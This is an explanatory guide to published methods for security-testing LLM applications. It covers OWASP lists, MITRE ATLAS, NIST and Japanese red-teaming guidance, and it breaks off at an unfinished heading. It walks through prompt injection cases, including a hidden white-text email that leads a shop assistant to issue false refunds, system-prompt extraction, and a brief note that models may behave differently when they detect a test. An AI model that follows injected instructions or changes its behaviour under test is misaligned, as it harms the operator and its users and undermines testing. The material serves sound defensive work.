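# Published guides and methods for testing the security of LLM applications

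## LLM applications, how they are attacked and the ways of testing them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text one small piece, or token, at a time. An LLM application, such as a support chatbot or an email summariser, combines a model with prompts, data sources, tools and an interface. Security testing checks whether someone can make the application leak data, take actions its owner never approved, or stop working for other people. Community projects, government agencies, standards bodies, AI developers and security firms all publish guides to this testing. The guides use different terms, and some cover only the model while others cover the whole product, so a tester needs to know the parts of an application before choosing a guide.

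### The parts of an LLM application

An online shop might put a support assistant on its website. The assistant uses the shop's help documents to answer questions, reads the emails that customers send to the support address, and can issue refunds. The shop rents the underlying model from an AI developer instead of training its own, and sends text to it over the internet.

The shop's developers wrote a system prompt, a block of plain-language instructions that the application places before all other text it sends the model. The prompt gives the assistant a role (polite support agent) and rules, including that it may refund an order only if the order record shows a return. The help documents sit in a search index. When a customer asks about delivery times, the application searches the index and adds the best-matching passages to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation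 (RAG). The assistant also has tools, including one that opens an email and another that takes an order number and an amount and refunds the money. The model only writes the refund request, and ordinary software with access to the payment system carries it out. The application's memory is the conversation so far, which it resends with every new message because the model retains nothing between calls.

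The model's output can also be an attack route. Most of it appears as a reply in the customer's browser, and if the shop's page displays whatever the model writes, an attack can arrive as a link or code in that reply. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, warns in its catalogue of attacks on AI systems that an application may insert model output directly into a web page, or into a command that runs without human supervision.

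When a customer sends a message, the application combines it with the system prompt, the earlier conversation and any content it has retrieved, and passes all of this to the model. The model produces text, which goes either to the browser or to a tool. The tool's result returns to the model as further input. This loop makes the assistant an agent, meaning an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions through tools.

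LLM applications also contain ordinary web software, with logins, input checks and rate limits, which can fail in ordinary ways. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing product in which Microsoft's AI red team found an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a media library. A crafted video file could make the service send requests to internal systems, and the attack did not rely on a weakness in any AI model.

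### One stream of text

When an LLM application handles a shop's email, the model receives the shop's rules and a stranger's message as one text. NIST traces many of the security flaws in LLM applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that the model predicts the most likely next token from the text so far, and nothing in that procedure distinguishes commands from material to work on. Developers can put tags around the email to mark it as data, which makes attacks harder, but the tags are part of the same text and don't create a separate channel.

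Older systems also mixed commands with data. The telephone network once carried its control signals on the same line as the voices, so a caller could whistle commands into it. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts how a new standard in the 1980s stopped this by moving the commands to a separate channel. SQL injection exploits the same mistake in web applications, where an attacker types database commands into a form and the database runs them.

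Sources disagree about whether it helps to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. NIST calls the two similar. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection can be fixed with parameterised queries, which prevent the database from ever interpreting user input as an instruction. Language models have no equivalent fix, and he thinks it very possible that they never will. Bullwinkel and colleagues are more hopeful. They expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, which layered defences have largely contained but not eliminated. Their view is closer to David C's than it looks, since they also say that one must assume a model will produce arbitrary output once it receives untrusted text.

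Both positions imply that a test of the shop assistant should give priority to what the model could do if fooled, though knowing how hard it is to fool is also useful. David C describes the worst case as whatever an attacker could do if given the tools directly, which here means open access to refunds.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it and indirect if it arrives in content the model reads. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre lists web pages, documents, emails and tickets as sources of indirect injection. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community body, ranks prompt injection first in its Top 10 list of risks for LLM applications.

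In a direct injection, a customer who never returned her headphones might write to a shop's chatbot as though she were a manager, say that the returns rule is suspended for the day, and ask for her money. The system prompt contains the rule, but the model has only text from which to judge whether her message overrides it. If the model accepts her claim, it writes a refund request, and the shop loses the money unless the payment software checks the order record itself. The same customer might instead ask for the system prompt. NIST cites research in which a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain pairs of models and datasets, though that work predates March 2025 and newer models may do better.

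In an indirect injection, the attacker puts instructions in content the assistant will read, without using the chat himself. For example, he emails the support address with a question about shoe sizes and adds a paragraph for the assistant in white text on a white background. In it he asks for a refund on his order, or for a link to his website in whatever the assistant writes next. When a member of staff asks for a summary of the morning's messages, the assistant reads the email and includes the link, which the member of staff has little reason to distrust. Bullwinkel and colleagues use almost the same example, a scammer's email to an assistant that summarises a user's inbox. NIST notes that the person harmed by an indirect injection is often the application's own user.

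A tester who only types into the chat window does not test the email route. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing*, a chapter of a community reference on AI security, therefore has testers send attack text along the same path that untrusted data takes, through the same filters. Testers can also check whether the application follows a design rule that David C credits to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. For example, a stranger on the internet cannot issue refunds, so the assistant should not have the refund tool while it handles a stranger's email.

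### Four kinds of assessment

A penetration test is an authorised, time-limited attempt to find and exploit flaws in a defined system. NIST's glossary entry *Penetration Testing* adds that most such tests involve looking for combinations of vulnerabilities that together give more access than any one alone. In-house or contracted security specialists do the work. They need written permission, a scope, a deadline and usually some test accounts. They deliver a list of flaws, each with the steps to reproduce it, a severity and a suggested fix. At the shop they would try to read another customer's orders, call the refund function with an invented order number, and check whether code in a reply runs in the browser.

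Red teaming is adversarial testing towards a goal. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it, so a red team at the shop might try to get paid, by any route, for an order that never existed. The team works from that goal, a description of the person to imitate (who may be a scammer or an innocent customer) and the product as users see it. It needs more than security skills. For example, Microsoft's red team has called in subject experts to judge material that neither its own staff nor a model could assess. The team reports the attacks that succeeded and sometimes finds a type of harm nobody had listed. Fixing the problems is a separate job, and at Microsoft the product teams do it.

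Red teaming also has a narrower meaning that can mislead a buyer. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, defines it as a search for vulnerabilities in generative AI models and describes exercises in which testers enter prompts to see whether a model generates harmful content. A report on such an exercise could cover abusive language in detail without mentioning refunds. Ofcom also notes that results from different exercises are hard to compare because red teamers adapt their attacks to each model.

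Benchmark evaluation isn't tailored in that way, but its results can be compared across models. Evaluators give every model the same fixed set of items and score the answers by the same rules, often with another LLM as the grader. The result is a score, ideally with a margin of uncertainty. Ofcom describes one benchmark, from the industry group MLCommons in April 2024, with more than 43,000 prompts in 13 categories of harm. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice about draft guidance, lists the expected users as technical staff at AI developers, at organisations that deploy AI and at third-party evaluators. The shop could use benchmark scores to choose between two models, but it would learn almost nothing from them about its own refund rule, which appears in no public benchmark.

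Some benchmarks measure attacks. AgentDojo, which NIST lists, tests how easily instructions hidden in a tool's results hijack an agent. General guidance on benchmarks may still leave attacks out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in which ten governments' AI bodies cooperate, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in July 2026. That guidance explicitly excludes adversarial probing.

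In an audit, someone independent of the developers compares evidence with a set of requirements. The evidence is mostly records, such as policies, configuration files, access logs and reports of earlier tests. The auditor decides whether each requirement is met and explains why. At the shop, an auditor would ask whether anyone had tested the refund tool, when, and what happened to the findings. The answers are useful, but an auditor can do all of this without sending the assistant a message.

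The guides do not use these names consistently. The OWASP AI Exchange begins its chapter by equating penetration testing with conventional security testing, which it sets aside as well covered elsewhere. Later, it describes a penetration test for agents, with prompt injection as its first layer. The broader terms are also unsettled. NIST invited comments until 6 October 2026 on how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification in its draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Someone buying an "AI penetration test" will learn more from the scope and the list of deliverables than from the title.

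### Why the same test can pass once and fail the next time

A tester who sends a bad order number to an ordinary web form expects the same response each time. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026), a post by a security firm that sells penetration tests, contrasts a discount function, which must return 10 for an input of 100, with a request to summarise meeting notes, which has countless acceptable answers. The post offers no measurements, but the mechanism behind this difference is well understood.

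At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the application usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. An early draw can change the whole reply. A reply to the false shop manager that opens with an apology will probably end in a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" is much more likely to grant the refund. Some of the attacks in NIST's catalogue work by forcing that kind of opening. Because the trick might fail nine times and work on the tenth, a single failed attempt is little evidence that the application is secure. Developers can reduce the randomness and fix its starting point. NVISO accepts that this helps when repeating a test, but the same trick can still work in different words.

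Other causes lie outside the draw:

- The prompt itself changes. Someone edits a help document, or the conversation grows longer. The OWASP AI Exchange warns that rules which hold on the first turn may fail by the tenth.
- The model service changes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science lists compressed versions of a model, software bugs and configuration changes by the provider, and says they are hard to detect from overall scores.
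- The grader errs. Where an LLM marks the answers, two identical replies can get different marks, and the Network tells evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a sample.
- The model's behaviour may shift when something in the input suggests a test. The assistant could then pass in the test environment and fail with real customers.

The OWASP AI Exchange recommends running each attack many times, with the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that real customers get, and reporting how often it succeeded. It adds that a low success rate is no reason to dismiss an outcome that would do great harm. A refund trick that works once in two hundred attempts is still profitable for someone who can automate the attempts.

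A tester can test part of the shop assistant without the model, by sending a refund request straight to the payment software and seeing whether it checks the order record. The AI Exchange recommends testing tool calls separately in this way. It makes sense to do this early, because the result is definite and because a payment system that enforces the returns rule limits what any later injection can achieve.

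### The main documents

OWASP (2025) announced its red teaming guide for generative AI in January 2025, and a general AI testing guide followed in November, according to Practical DevSecOps, a training company. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a starter kit for testing LLM applications. ETSI, a European standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, worked with the OWASP AI Exchange to write a guide to red teaming agents. Japan's AI Safety Institute also has a red teaming guide, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC write formal standards for testing AI systems. The table lists the documents that someone testing an application like the shop assistant is likely to meet early on.

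| Publisher | Document | Date | What it offers a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP | GenAI Red Teaming Guide | January 2025 | A risk-based method covering models and the systems around them |
| OWASP | AI Testing Guide, version 1 | November 2025 | Repeatable tests for AI systems |
| Singapore IMDA | Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability, version 1.0 | 2026 | Tests of the whole application |
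| ETSI | TS 104 223 | By December 2025 | Baseline security requirements to check against |
| Cloud Security Alliance, with the OWASP AI Exchange | Agentic AI red teaming guide | No date in the AI Exchange's listing | Attack exercises for agents |
| Microsoft | *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* | January 2025 | Eight lessons and five case studies from its own red team |

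## Risk lists, testing methods and verification standards, and where they came from

OWASP's documents for LLM applications follow three that it had already written for websites. In 2003 it published a risk list, the Top 10 for web applications, which names and ranks flaws. In 2004 it published a testing method, now called the Web Security Testing Guide (WSTG), which gives testers steps to carry out. In 2009 it added the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a list of requirements that an assessor can mark as met or not met.

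An old flaw called OS command injection shows how the three differ. Some websites pass a visitor's text to the server's command line, and if the code does this carelessly, the visitor can add a command that the server will run. A developer reading the Top 10 learns that flaws of this type, which OWASP groups under "injection", are common and serious, and gets general advice on avoiding them. A tester reading the WSTG learns to add a harmless command to a value the site expects, such as a file name, and to look for the command's output in the reply. An auditor using the ASVS finds requirement 1.2.5, which begins "Verify that the application protects against OS command injection" and then gives the expected coding practices.

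Unlike a risk list, a testing method gives steps, inputs and a pass criterion, which states what result counts as a pass. The WSTG's test for command injection has all three. A Top 10 entry may describe an attack, but too generally to run as a test. An ASVS requirement has a pass criterion, but the assessor chooses the steps and inputs.

OWASP wrote the ASVS partly because firms were selling very different amounts of work under the same name. Mike Boberski, who led the project, said in Dark Reading's *New Open Standard Arrives For Gauging Security of Web Apps, Services* that it would help "differentiate between folks running tools and folks doing detailed design-based analysis". The original standard had four levels. The lowest required only automated scanning with some manual checking. The second added manual penetration testing, the third added a design review, and the fourth added a search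 for malicious code that the developers had planted. Buyers could name a level in a contract, and OWASP still lists procurement among the standard's uses. Version 5.0.0 came out in May 2025.

OWASP has since produced a similar set of documents for AI. The Top 10 for LLM Applications, first published in 2023, lists the risks, and the AI Testing Guide gives the testing method. The AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), modelled on the ASVS and now at version 1.0, has 191 requirements. OWASP describes the Top 10 lists as a way to raise awareness of risks and the AISVS as the detailed controls that reduce them.

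### The older penetration testing standards

Other documents explain how to run a penetration test from the first client meeting to the final report. The most cited ones are more than ten years old and were written for networks and conventional software.

| Document | Publisher and date | Phases |
|---|---|---|
| SP 800-115, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* | NIST, 2008 | Planning, discovery, attack, reporting |
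| Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) | A group of practitioners, around 2010 | Pre-engagement interactions, intelligence gathering, threat modelling, vulnerability analysis, exploitation, post-exploitation, reporting |
| Open Source Security Testing Methodology Manual (OSSTMM), version 3 | ISECOM, a non-profit institute, 2010 | Induction, interaction, inquest, intervention |

NIST's four-phase method loops from attack back to discovery, because a tester who breaks into one machine usually learns about others. PTES divides the same work into more phases. It separates finding a flaw from exploiting it, and adds a post-exploitation phase in which the tester works out what an attacker could gain from the break-in.

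The OSSTMM divides a test into four phases. In the induction phase, the tester learns the rules and limits of the environment. In the interaction phase, the tester probes what is exposed and which controls respond. In the inquest phase, the tester looks more closely at processes, settings and leaked information. In the intervention phase, the tester disturbs the target on purpose to see whether alarms go off and whether the service keeps running. The manual also covers people, buildings and telephone systems.

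Most of these phases reappear in guides for LLM applications, with different content. Planning still requires written permission, a scope and test accounts. Discovery at the shop means listing every source of text that reaches the model and every tool the model can call, as well as the usual inventory of servers and pages. Microsoft's red team starts with threat modelling, which means working out who might attack and what they would want, and it does this by reasoning backwards from the damage. Post-exploitation means finding out what the assistant can reach once someone has manipulated it, and David C's advice for the NCSC leads to the same question.

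ISO, IEC and IEEE also publish a family of general software testing standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119, which isn't specific to security.

### Inherited assumptions that fail

Testers of conventional software could usually repeat a result, work on a fixed version, trace a flaw to a definite location, and close it with a fix. They can do each of these less reliably when part of the product is a language model.

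A command injection that works for the tester will work again for the developer, but the refund email might succeed only once in two hundred attempts. At that rate, if the attempts are independent, there is about a 78% chance (0.995^50) that fifty in a row all fail, and the tester would need roughly 600 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Conventional test cases usually try each attack once, and any method that does so will miss this one nearly every time.

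A penetration test report normally names the software version it covers, and its findings hold until the next release. The shop's assistant can change without a release, so the shop needs to repeat the tests whenever the model, the system prompt or the help documents change.

A developer can fix command injection by finding the line that passes the visitor's text to the command line and rewriting it. When a model follows instructions in a stranger's email, the cause lies in some combination of its training, the system prompt and the wording of the email, and no line of code contains the mistake. NVISO warns that tracing such a failure to its source may need specialised tools and people from several teams. Testers of LLM applications often have to report a behaviour and the conditions that produce it, whereas in a conventional test they would name a file.

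Developers can't fully close a prompt injection flaw, because there is no equivalent of the parameterised query. They can only make the attack harder, for example by rewording the system prompt or blocking the phrases the tester used. NVISO describes a team whose chatbot had one rule, never to reveal its system prompt. The team's automated tests included the known tricks for getting round the rule, but two days after launch a user extracted the prompt with a variation the tests didn't include. NVISO doesn't name the team or give any data, so the story is only an illustration. Retesting after a fix can also miss an attack that still works. If the refund email worked once in two hundred attempts before the fix, fifty attempts afterwards would most likely all fail even if the fix did nothing.

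The assumptions still hold for the ordinary software around the model. If the payment software pays refunds without checking the order record, a tester can show the flaw with one request, and a developer can find the missing check and add it, which fixes the flaw for every possible email. NVISO also says that input validation, authentication and rate limits remain deterministic, so conventional tests still work on them.

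### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

The current edition is the Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026, which OWASP (2026) dates to 3 August. It is the third edition, and only the first two entries kept their rank. The previous ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary by Invicti, which sells security scanners. The examples apply each entry to the shop.

| 2026 rank | Entry | 2025 rank | What it could look like at the shop |
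|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | Hidden text in an email steers the assistant |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | A reply includes another customer's address |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | The assistant can refund any order, for any amount |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | The shop installs a plugin that someone has tampered with |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Someone plants false text in data used to train the model |
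| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | A script runs up the shop's bill for model calls |
| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a deadline for returns |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | A customer extracts the refund rules and the list of tools |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | The search index returns a staff-only document |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | The shop's page runs code that the model wrote |

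For the first time, OWASP checked its ranking against a record of incidents. Practitioners voted, as before, and their votes count for three-quarters of the ranking. The other quarter comes from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

The practitioner vote and the incident record differ most on misinformation, which ranks near the bottom in the vote and near the top by incidents. They also differ on prompt injection, which would have dropped out of the top ten on incident counts alone.

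Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation for the low number of recorded attacks: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". Invicti takes the low count as a sign that the defences work. But the count would also be low if the databases rarely recorded injection. Public vulnerability databases mostly hold flaws in products that many organisations share, and a shop whose own assistant paid a false refund has little reason to file an entry. NVISO cites a figure from HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes (these pay outsiders for finding flaws), that suggests records are missing. Valid reports of prompt injection on such programmes grew by 540% in 2025. But that is a growth rate without a starting number, so it doesn't settle whether the databases are missing many cases.

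The ranking is a poor guide to the order of testing because it combines opinions and incidents from many different applications, while the shop's risks depend on what its assistant can do. Improper output handling is last on the list, but a tester can check in a few minutes whether the shop's page runs code from a reply, and a failure would be serious.

The new order also makes the numbers ambiguous. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition and means unbounded consumption in the 2026 edition. A developer who reads "LLM06" in a report without a year could limit the number of requests when the tester wanted a refund tool restricted.

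OWASP also distinguishes this list from its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models that work as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act through tools and carry memory between sessions. The shop assistant answers questions from documents and moves money, so its tester needs both lists.

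### MITRE ATLAS

ATLAS is a catalogue of how attackers target AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit that does research for the government, created it in October 2020 as a counterpart to its ATT&CK catalogue, which describes attackers' behaviour in ordinary networks. Both are organised into tactics and techniques. A tactic is something the attacker wants at one stage of an attack, such as getting in or stealing data, and a technique is a way of achieving it.

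Version 2026.07 of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, and MITRE links 14 of them to an equivalent in ATT&CK. The two that exist only in ATLAS are AI Model Access, which covers ways of reaching a model, and AI Attack Staging, which covers preparation such as training a stand-in copy of the target.

The MITRE ATLAS catalogue has grown quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques in the September 2025 release. The following month, MITRE added a sixteenth tactic, Lateral Movement, which covers attackers moving from one part of an AI environment to another. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies that added or helped to update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and over 20 case studies, and widened the coverage of agents. MITRE now releases a new version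 each month, so a test report that cites a technique should also give the version.

Each technique has a description, the kinds of system it applies to, and a maturity rating that records how much evidence exists for its use. "Feasible" means researchers have made it work in an academic setting. "Demonstrated" means a red team or a similar exercise has made it work on a realistic system. "Realized" means attackers have used it in a real incident. A tester with two days might start with the realized techniques. But the rating reflects evidence from anywhere in the world, so the shop's own chance of facing a technique could be higher or lower than its rating suggests.

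ATLAS is a list under the check for steps, inputs and a pass criterion. Thoughtworks' *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), an entry in the consultancy's review of technologies, calls it a taxonomy and recommends it for threat modelling because teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks. MITRE has begun to add something closer to a method: Cunningham and Dotter report that the project wrote playbooks for imitating attacks, starting with prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. Their code lets testers swap one model for another. MITRE plans to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its tool for automating simulated attacks.

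### One refund traced through four documents

An attacker keeps the shoes he bought and emails the shop a question about delivery times. The email also contains an instruction, hidden in white text, to refund the order. The shop's LLM assistant writes a refund request, and the payment software issues the refund without checking the order record for a return.

The **OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications** has two entries relevant to the tester. Prompt injection covers how an attacker gets in, and excessive agency covers what the attacker can gain. OWASP gives three causes of excessive agency: too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, the previous edition's entry, illustrates these causes with an assistant that has access to someone's mailbox. A malicious email gets it to forward private messages to the attacker.

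All three causes apply at the shop. The assistant can use a refund tool even when answering a question about delivery, the tool works on any order, and no human approves the payment. As a remedy, OWASP advises developers to enforce permissions in the downstream system instead of letting the model decide what it may do, and to have a user approve actions such as publishing a post. The tester still needs a way to find out whether this assistant has the flaw.

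**MITRE ATLAS.** The payout corresponds to technique AML.T0053, *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, in which adversaries use their access to an AI agent to invoke the tools it can reach. MITRE lists the injection as a separate technique, so the attack is a sequence of two techniques. This helps the tester explain the attack to staff who monitor the shop's systems for intrusions, since they may already sort their alerts by ATT&CK technique. The definition of AML.T0053 also covers agents that run code or search a database, so the tester has to work out that the shop's refund tool is the one worth attacking.

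OWASP's AI Testing Guide has a test case for indirect prompt injection. The tester puts instructions into content that the application will read, gets the application to process it, and checks whether the model followed them. The test case has steps, inputs and a pass criterion, like the WSTG's test for command injection. But because OWASP wrote it for any LLM application, its sample inputs can't mention the shop's refund tool or imitate emails from the shop's customers. A model that ignores a generic instruction might still act on one that looks like a message from the returns department.

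OWASP gives requirement C9.4.3 as an example on the front page of its AISVS project: "Verify that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule." Credentials are the keys or passwords that software uses to identify itself, and replacing them regularly limits the damage if someone steals one. The shop could meet this requirement and still pay the attacker, because the assistant uses the credentials for him.

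The tester therefore has to find which of the 191 requirements would have stopped this refund, and the chapters on agents and access control are the obvious places to look. The shop can also write its own requirement in the same form, such as "Verify that the payment software refuses a refund unless the order record shows a return." An assessor can check this by sending one request directly to the payment software.

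Even with all four documents open, the tester has several decisions left:

- **The route.** He should send a real email to the support address. If he pastes the text into the chat window, he won't learn whether the mail software removes white text before the model sees it.
- **The orders.** He needs test orders with no return on record, and an arrangement with the shop so that no real money leaves its account.
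- **What counts as success.** The model may write a refund request that the payment software then rejects. He should count requests and payments separately. Thirty requests and no payments in 200 emails would mean that the model is easy to fool and that the payment check is holding.
- **The number of attempts and wordings.** Two hundred copies of one email show how reliably that email works. They say little about other emails.
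- **The pass criterion.** The shop might accept an occasional refund request that goes nowhere and still decide that a single wrongful payment is a failure.

### Why a scan can't make an application "Top 10 compliant"

A scanner for LLM applications typically sends a stored set of attack prompts to the application and uses software to grade the replies. Calling the application "OWASP Top 10 compliant" after such a scan treats a risk list as a verification standard, but the list has no requirements for an application to meet. *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*, published by the risk management software company CyberSaint, states that neither of OWASP's two AI lists is a compliance framework. OWASP likewise described the 2021 edition of its web Top 10 as an awareness document and pointed readers who wanted a standard to the ASVS.

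The label also overstates what the scanner did. Prompts sent through a chat window can reveal prompt injection, some leaks of private data and some exposure of the system prompt. To find out where the shop got its plugins, who could alter the training data, or whether the refund tool has wider permissions than it needs, somebody has to read records and settings.

The list is still useful for planning a test. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* notes that security teams use it as a coverage checklist for threat modelling and red teaming. A tester can go through the ten entries with the shop and write down which ones the test will cover, how, and which ones it will leave out. A buyer should ask for the same detail in a scan report, for example: "We sent 400 injection prompts through the chat window to the model version named below. Two replies revealed part of the system prompt. We did not test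 email, plugins or the permissions of the refund tool."

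## Planning and running a red team exercise with government guides

Testers can report what they covered and left out only if someone decided the scope beforehand. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into 15 numbered steps. The first is management's decision to hold an exercise, and the last is a check that the fixes worked. The guide is for managers and executives at firms that build or provide LLM applications, so many of its pages cover budgets, permissions and who must talk to whom.

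The Japan AI Safety Institute published version 1.00 of its red teaming guide in September 2024. It then ran an exercise on an application with RAG, wrote up each step, and published version 1.10 on 31 March 2025, which was still the latest version on its website in August 2026. The institute revised its companion document on what to evaluate, *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), on 7 July 2026 to take account of agents, but it has not done the same for the red teaming guide. The red teaming guide covers applications whose model output drives other software, which includes the refund tool, but it discusses AI agents mainly as something testers can use to write attacks, so the shop will have to work out many of the refund tests for itself.

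### The fifteen steps

| Process | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and preparation | 1 | Management approves a written proposal for the exercise |
| | 2 | The product's manager finds the money and people, and hires outsiders if necessary |
| | 3 | The red team studies the application and writes a plan |
| | 4 | The team prepares the test environment, accounts and logs |
| | 5 | Everyone agrees whom to call in an emergency and when to stop |
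| Planning and conducting attacks | 6 | The team writes risk scenarios: what could go wrong, where, and with what damage |
| | 7 | The team turns these into attack scenarios |
| | 8 | The team carries out the attacks |
| | 9 | The team keeps records throughout |
| | 10 | The shop closes the test accounts and restores any defences it relaxed |
| Reporting and improvement | 11 | The team analyses the results |
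| | 12 | The team writes its report, and the people who run the application check the facts |
| | 13 | The product's manager writes a final report on the business impact |
| | 14 | The manager plans the repairs and management approves them |
| | 15 | Management follows up, and the team tests again if necessary |

An exercise before release normally goes through all 15 steps. The institute wants the first exercise to happen before release, and it advises the red team to start analysing risks while the developers are still designing the product, when changes are easier to make. Later exercises can cover just a single component or a new type of attack. Reasons to hold one include changes to the model, the system prompt or the data the application handles, and the addition of a new security measure.

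### Who does what

The red team consists of attack planners and AI system experts. The attack planners choose and carry out the attacks. They need to know both AI attacks and conventional security, and they must be independent of the manager responsible for the product. The AI system experts include data scientists and people who know the business. At the shop, the most useful expert would probably be someone from the payments team who has dealt with refund fraud.

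The product's manager stays outside the red team but takes part throughout, supplying diagrams, test accounts and information about release dates. Staff from information security and risk management help judge the damage an attack could do. The institute also wants an executive in charge of the whole exercise, because fixes cost money and can delay a launch.

A small company will probably hire outside attack planners. The institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information, forbids subcontracting, allows audits, and states who is liable if the exercise breaks something.

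The red team reports the facts, and the product's manager later writes a report on business impact and priorities. This makes sense because outsiders rarely know what an hour without refunds would cost. But a manager with a launch date has a reason to understate the damage. The shop could guard against this by giving executives both reports, with the red team's unedited.

### Scoring the risks

At step 3 the team traces what enters the model and where its output goes. It also collects the system prompt, the permissions of every plugin, the existing filters and the request limits. The team checks whether the shop bought each component, adapted it from open-source software or built it, because this determines how closely testers can examine it. The shop can show testers everything about its own refund code, but it rents the model, so they can test the model only from outside.

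At step 6 the team writes scenarios under seven headings: toxic output, misinformation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security and robustness. The shop decides how high a standard it needs under each. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety Detailed Explanation Document* (2025), an annex to the guide, contains a sample scoring method. The team rates each scenario from 1 to 3 on how easy the attack is and on how much damage it would do, then adds the two ratings. A scenario that totals 5 or 6 is high and requires action on the current system. One that totals 3 or 4 is medium and may wait until the shop next replaces the system. One that totals 2 requires no action.

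The refund email with hidden text scores 3 for ease, since it takes no special knowledge and attackers can reuse known tricks. Damage is harder to rate because the sample levels cover shutdowns, leaks and disruption to users, but not direct financial loss. A single false refund looks like a 1, which makes the total 4. If someone posts the trick on a forum and hundreds of people copy it, a 3 is fairer and the total is 6. The institute offers the method only as an example, so the shop should write its own damage levels in terms of money.

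The annex also includes seven worked scenarios for a chatbot that answers from a company's internal documents. They include malicious prompts, false data in the document store, a flood of requests, and an administrator who uploads a confidential file by mistake. The sample marks six for testing and leaves out the one in which employees read documents they have no right to see, because the test environment does not manage access permissions. If the live product does manage them, that scenario remains untested. The institute asks teams to document high-risk scenarios they decide not to run, and those the test environment can't reproduce belong on the same list.

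### A plan for the shop assistant

The planning steps could produce the following plan for the shop. The figures are illustrative.

**Scope**

- The test covers the chat window, the support mailbox, the index of help documents, the system prompt, the refund tool and the payment software.
- It excludes the AI developer's servers and the model's training data. It also excludes flooding the model with requests, which could break the developer's terms of use and slow the service for other customers.
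- Most of the work takes place on a staging copy with the live model version, mail software and permissions. It holds 20 test orders with no return on record, and refunds go to a dummy account.
- The team repeats its successful attacks on the live assistant, using test orders worth very little.
- Testers receive the system prompt, the tool definitions and the logs. One of them gets none of this and starts, like a stranger, from the website and the support address.
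- A refund attack succeeds fully when the payment software records a payment. For outdated libraries, a version number is proof enough.
- The schedule allows two weeks for testing and two for repairs before launch.

**Attack scenarios**

The institute suggests checking, for each attack, whether the malicious text reaches the model, whether the model produces the harmful output, and whether that output does damage once it leaves the model. These checks show which layer stopped a failed attack.

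| Attack | Getting to the model | Output the attacker needs | Damage outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund email | White text survives the mail software | A refund request for an unreturned order | The payment software pays |
| Altered help page | The search index picks up the edited page | An answer containing the attacker's link | The customer's browser shows it as a working link |
| Another customer's order | The question passes the input filter | The other customer's address | The output filter lets it through |
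| Code in a summary | An email asks the assistant to repeat a script | A summary that includes the script | A staff member's browser runs it |
| Abusive reply | A role-play request passes the input filter | An insult aimed at the customer's nationality | The insult appears in the chat window |

**Stop conditions**

- A real customer's data appears in a reply. The team stops that scenario and tells the shop's privacy lead the same day.
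- A refund goes to a real customer, or touches an order outside the test list. The team stops all work and the shop switches off the refund tool.
- The live assistant takes more than twice its usual time to answer for five minutes. The team pauses its live tests.
- The shop sees an attack that isn't in the team's log. All testing pauses until the shop knows whether a real attacker is at work.
- The AI developer suspends the account or objects to the traffic.

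Only the executive in charge can restart the exercise. If a test refund succeeds on the staging copy, the team continues but tells the shop within the hour, because the institute wants serious flaws shared immediately, before the report.

### Running the attacks and reporting them

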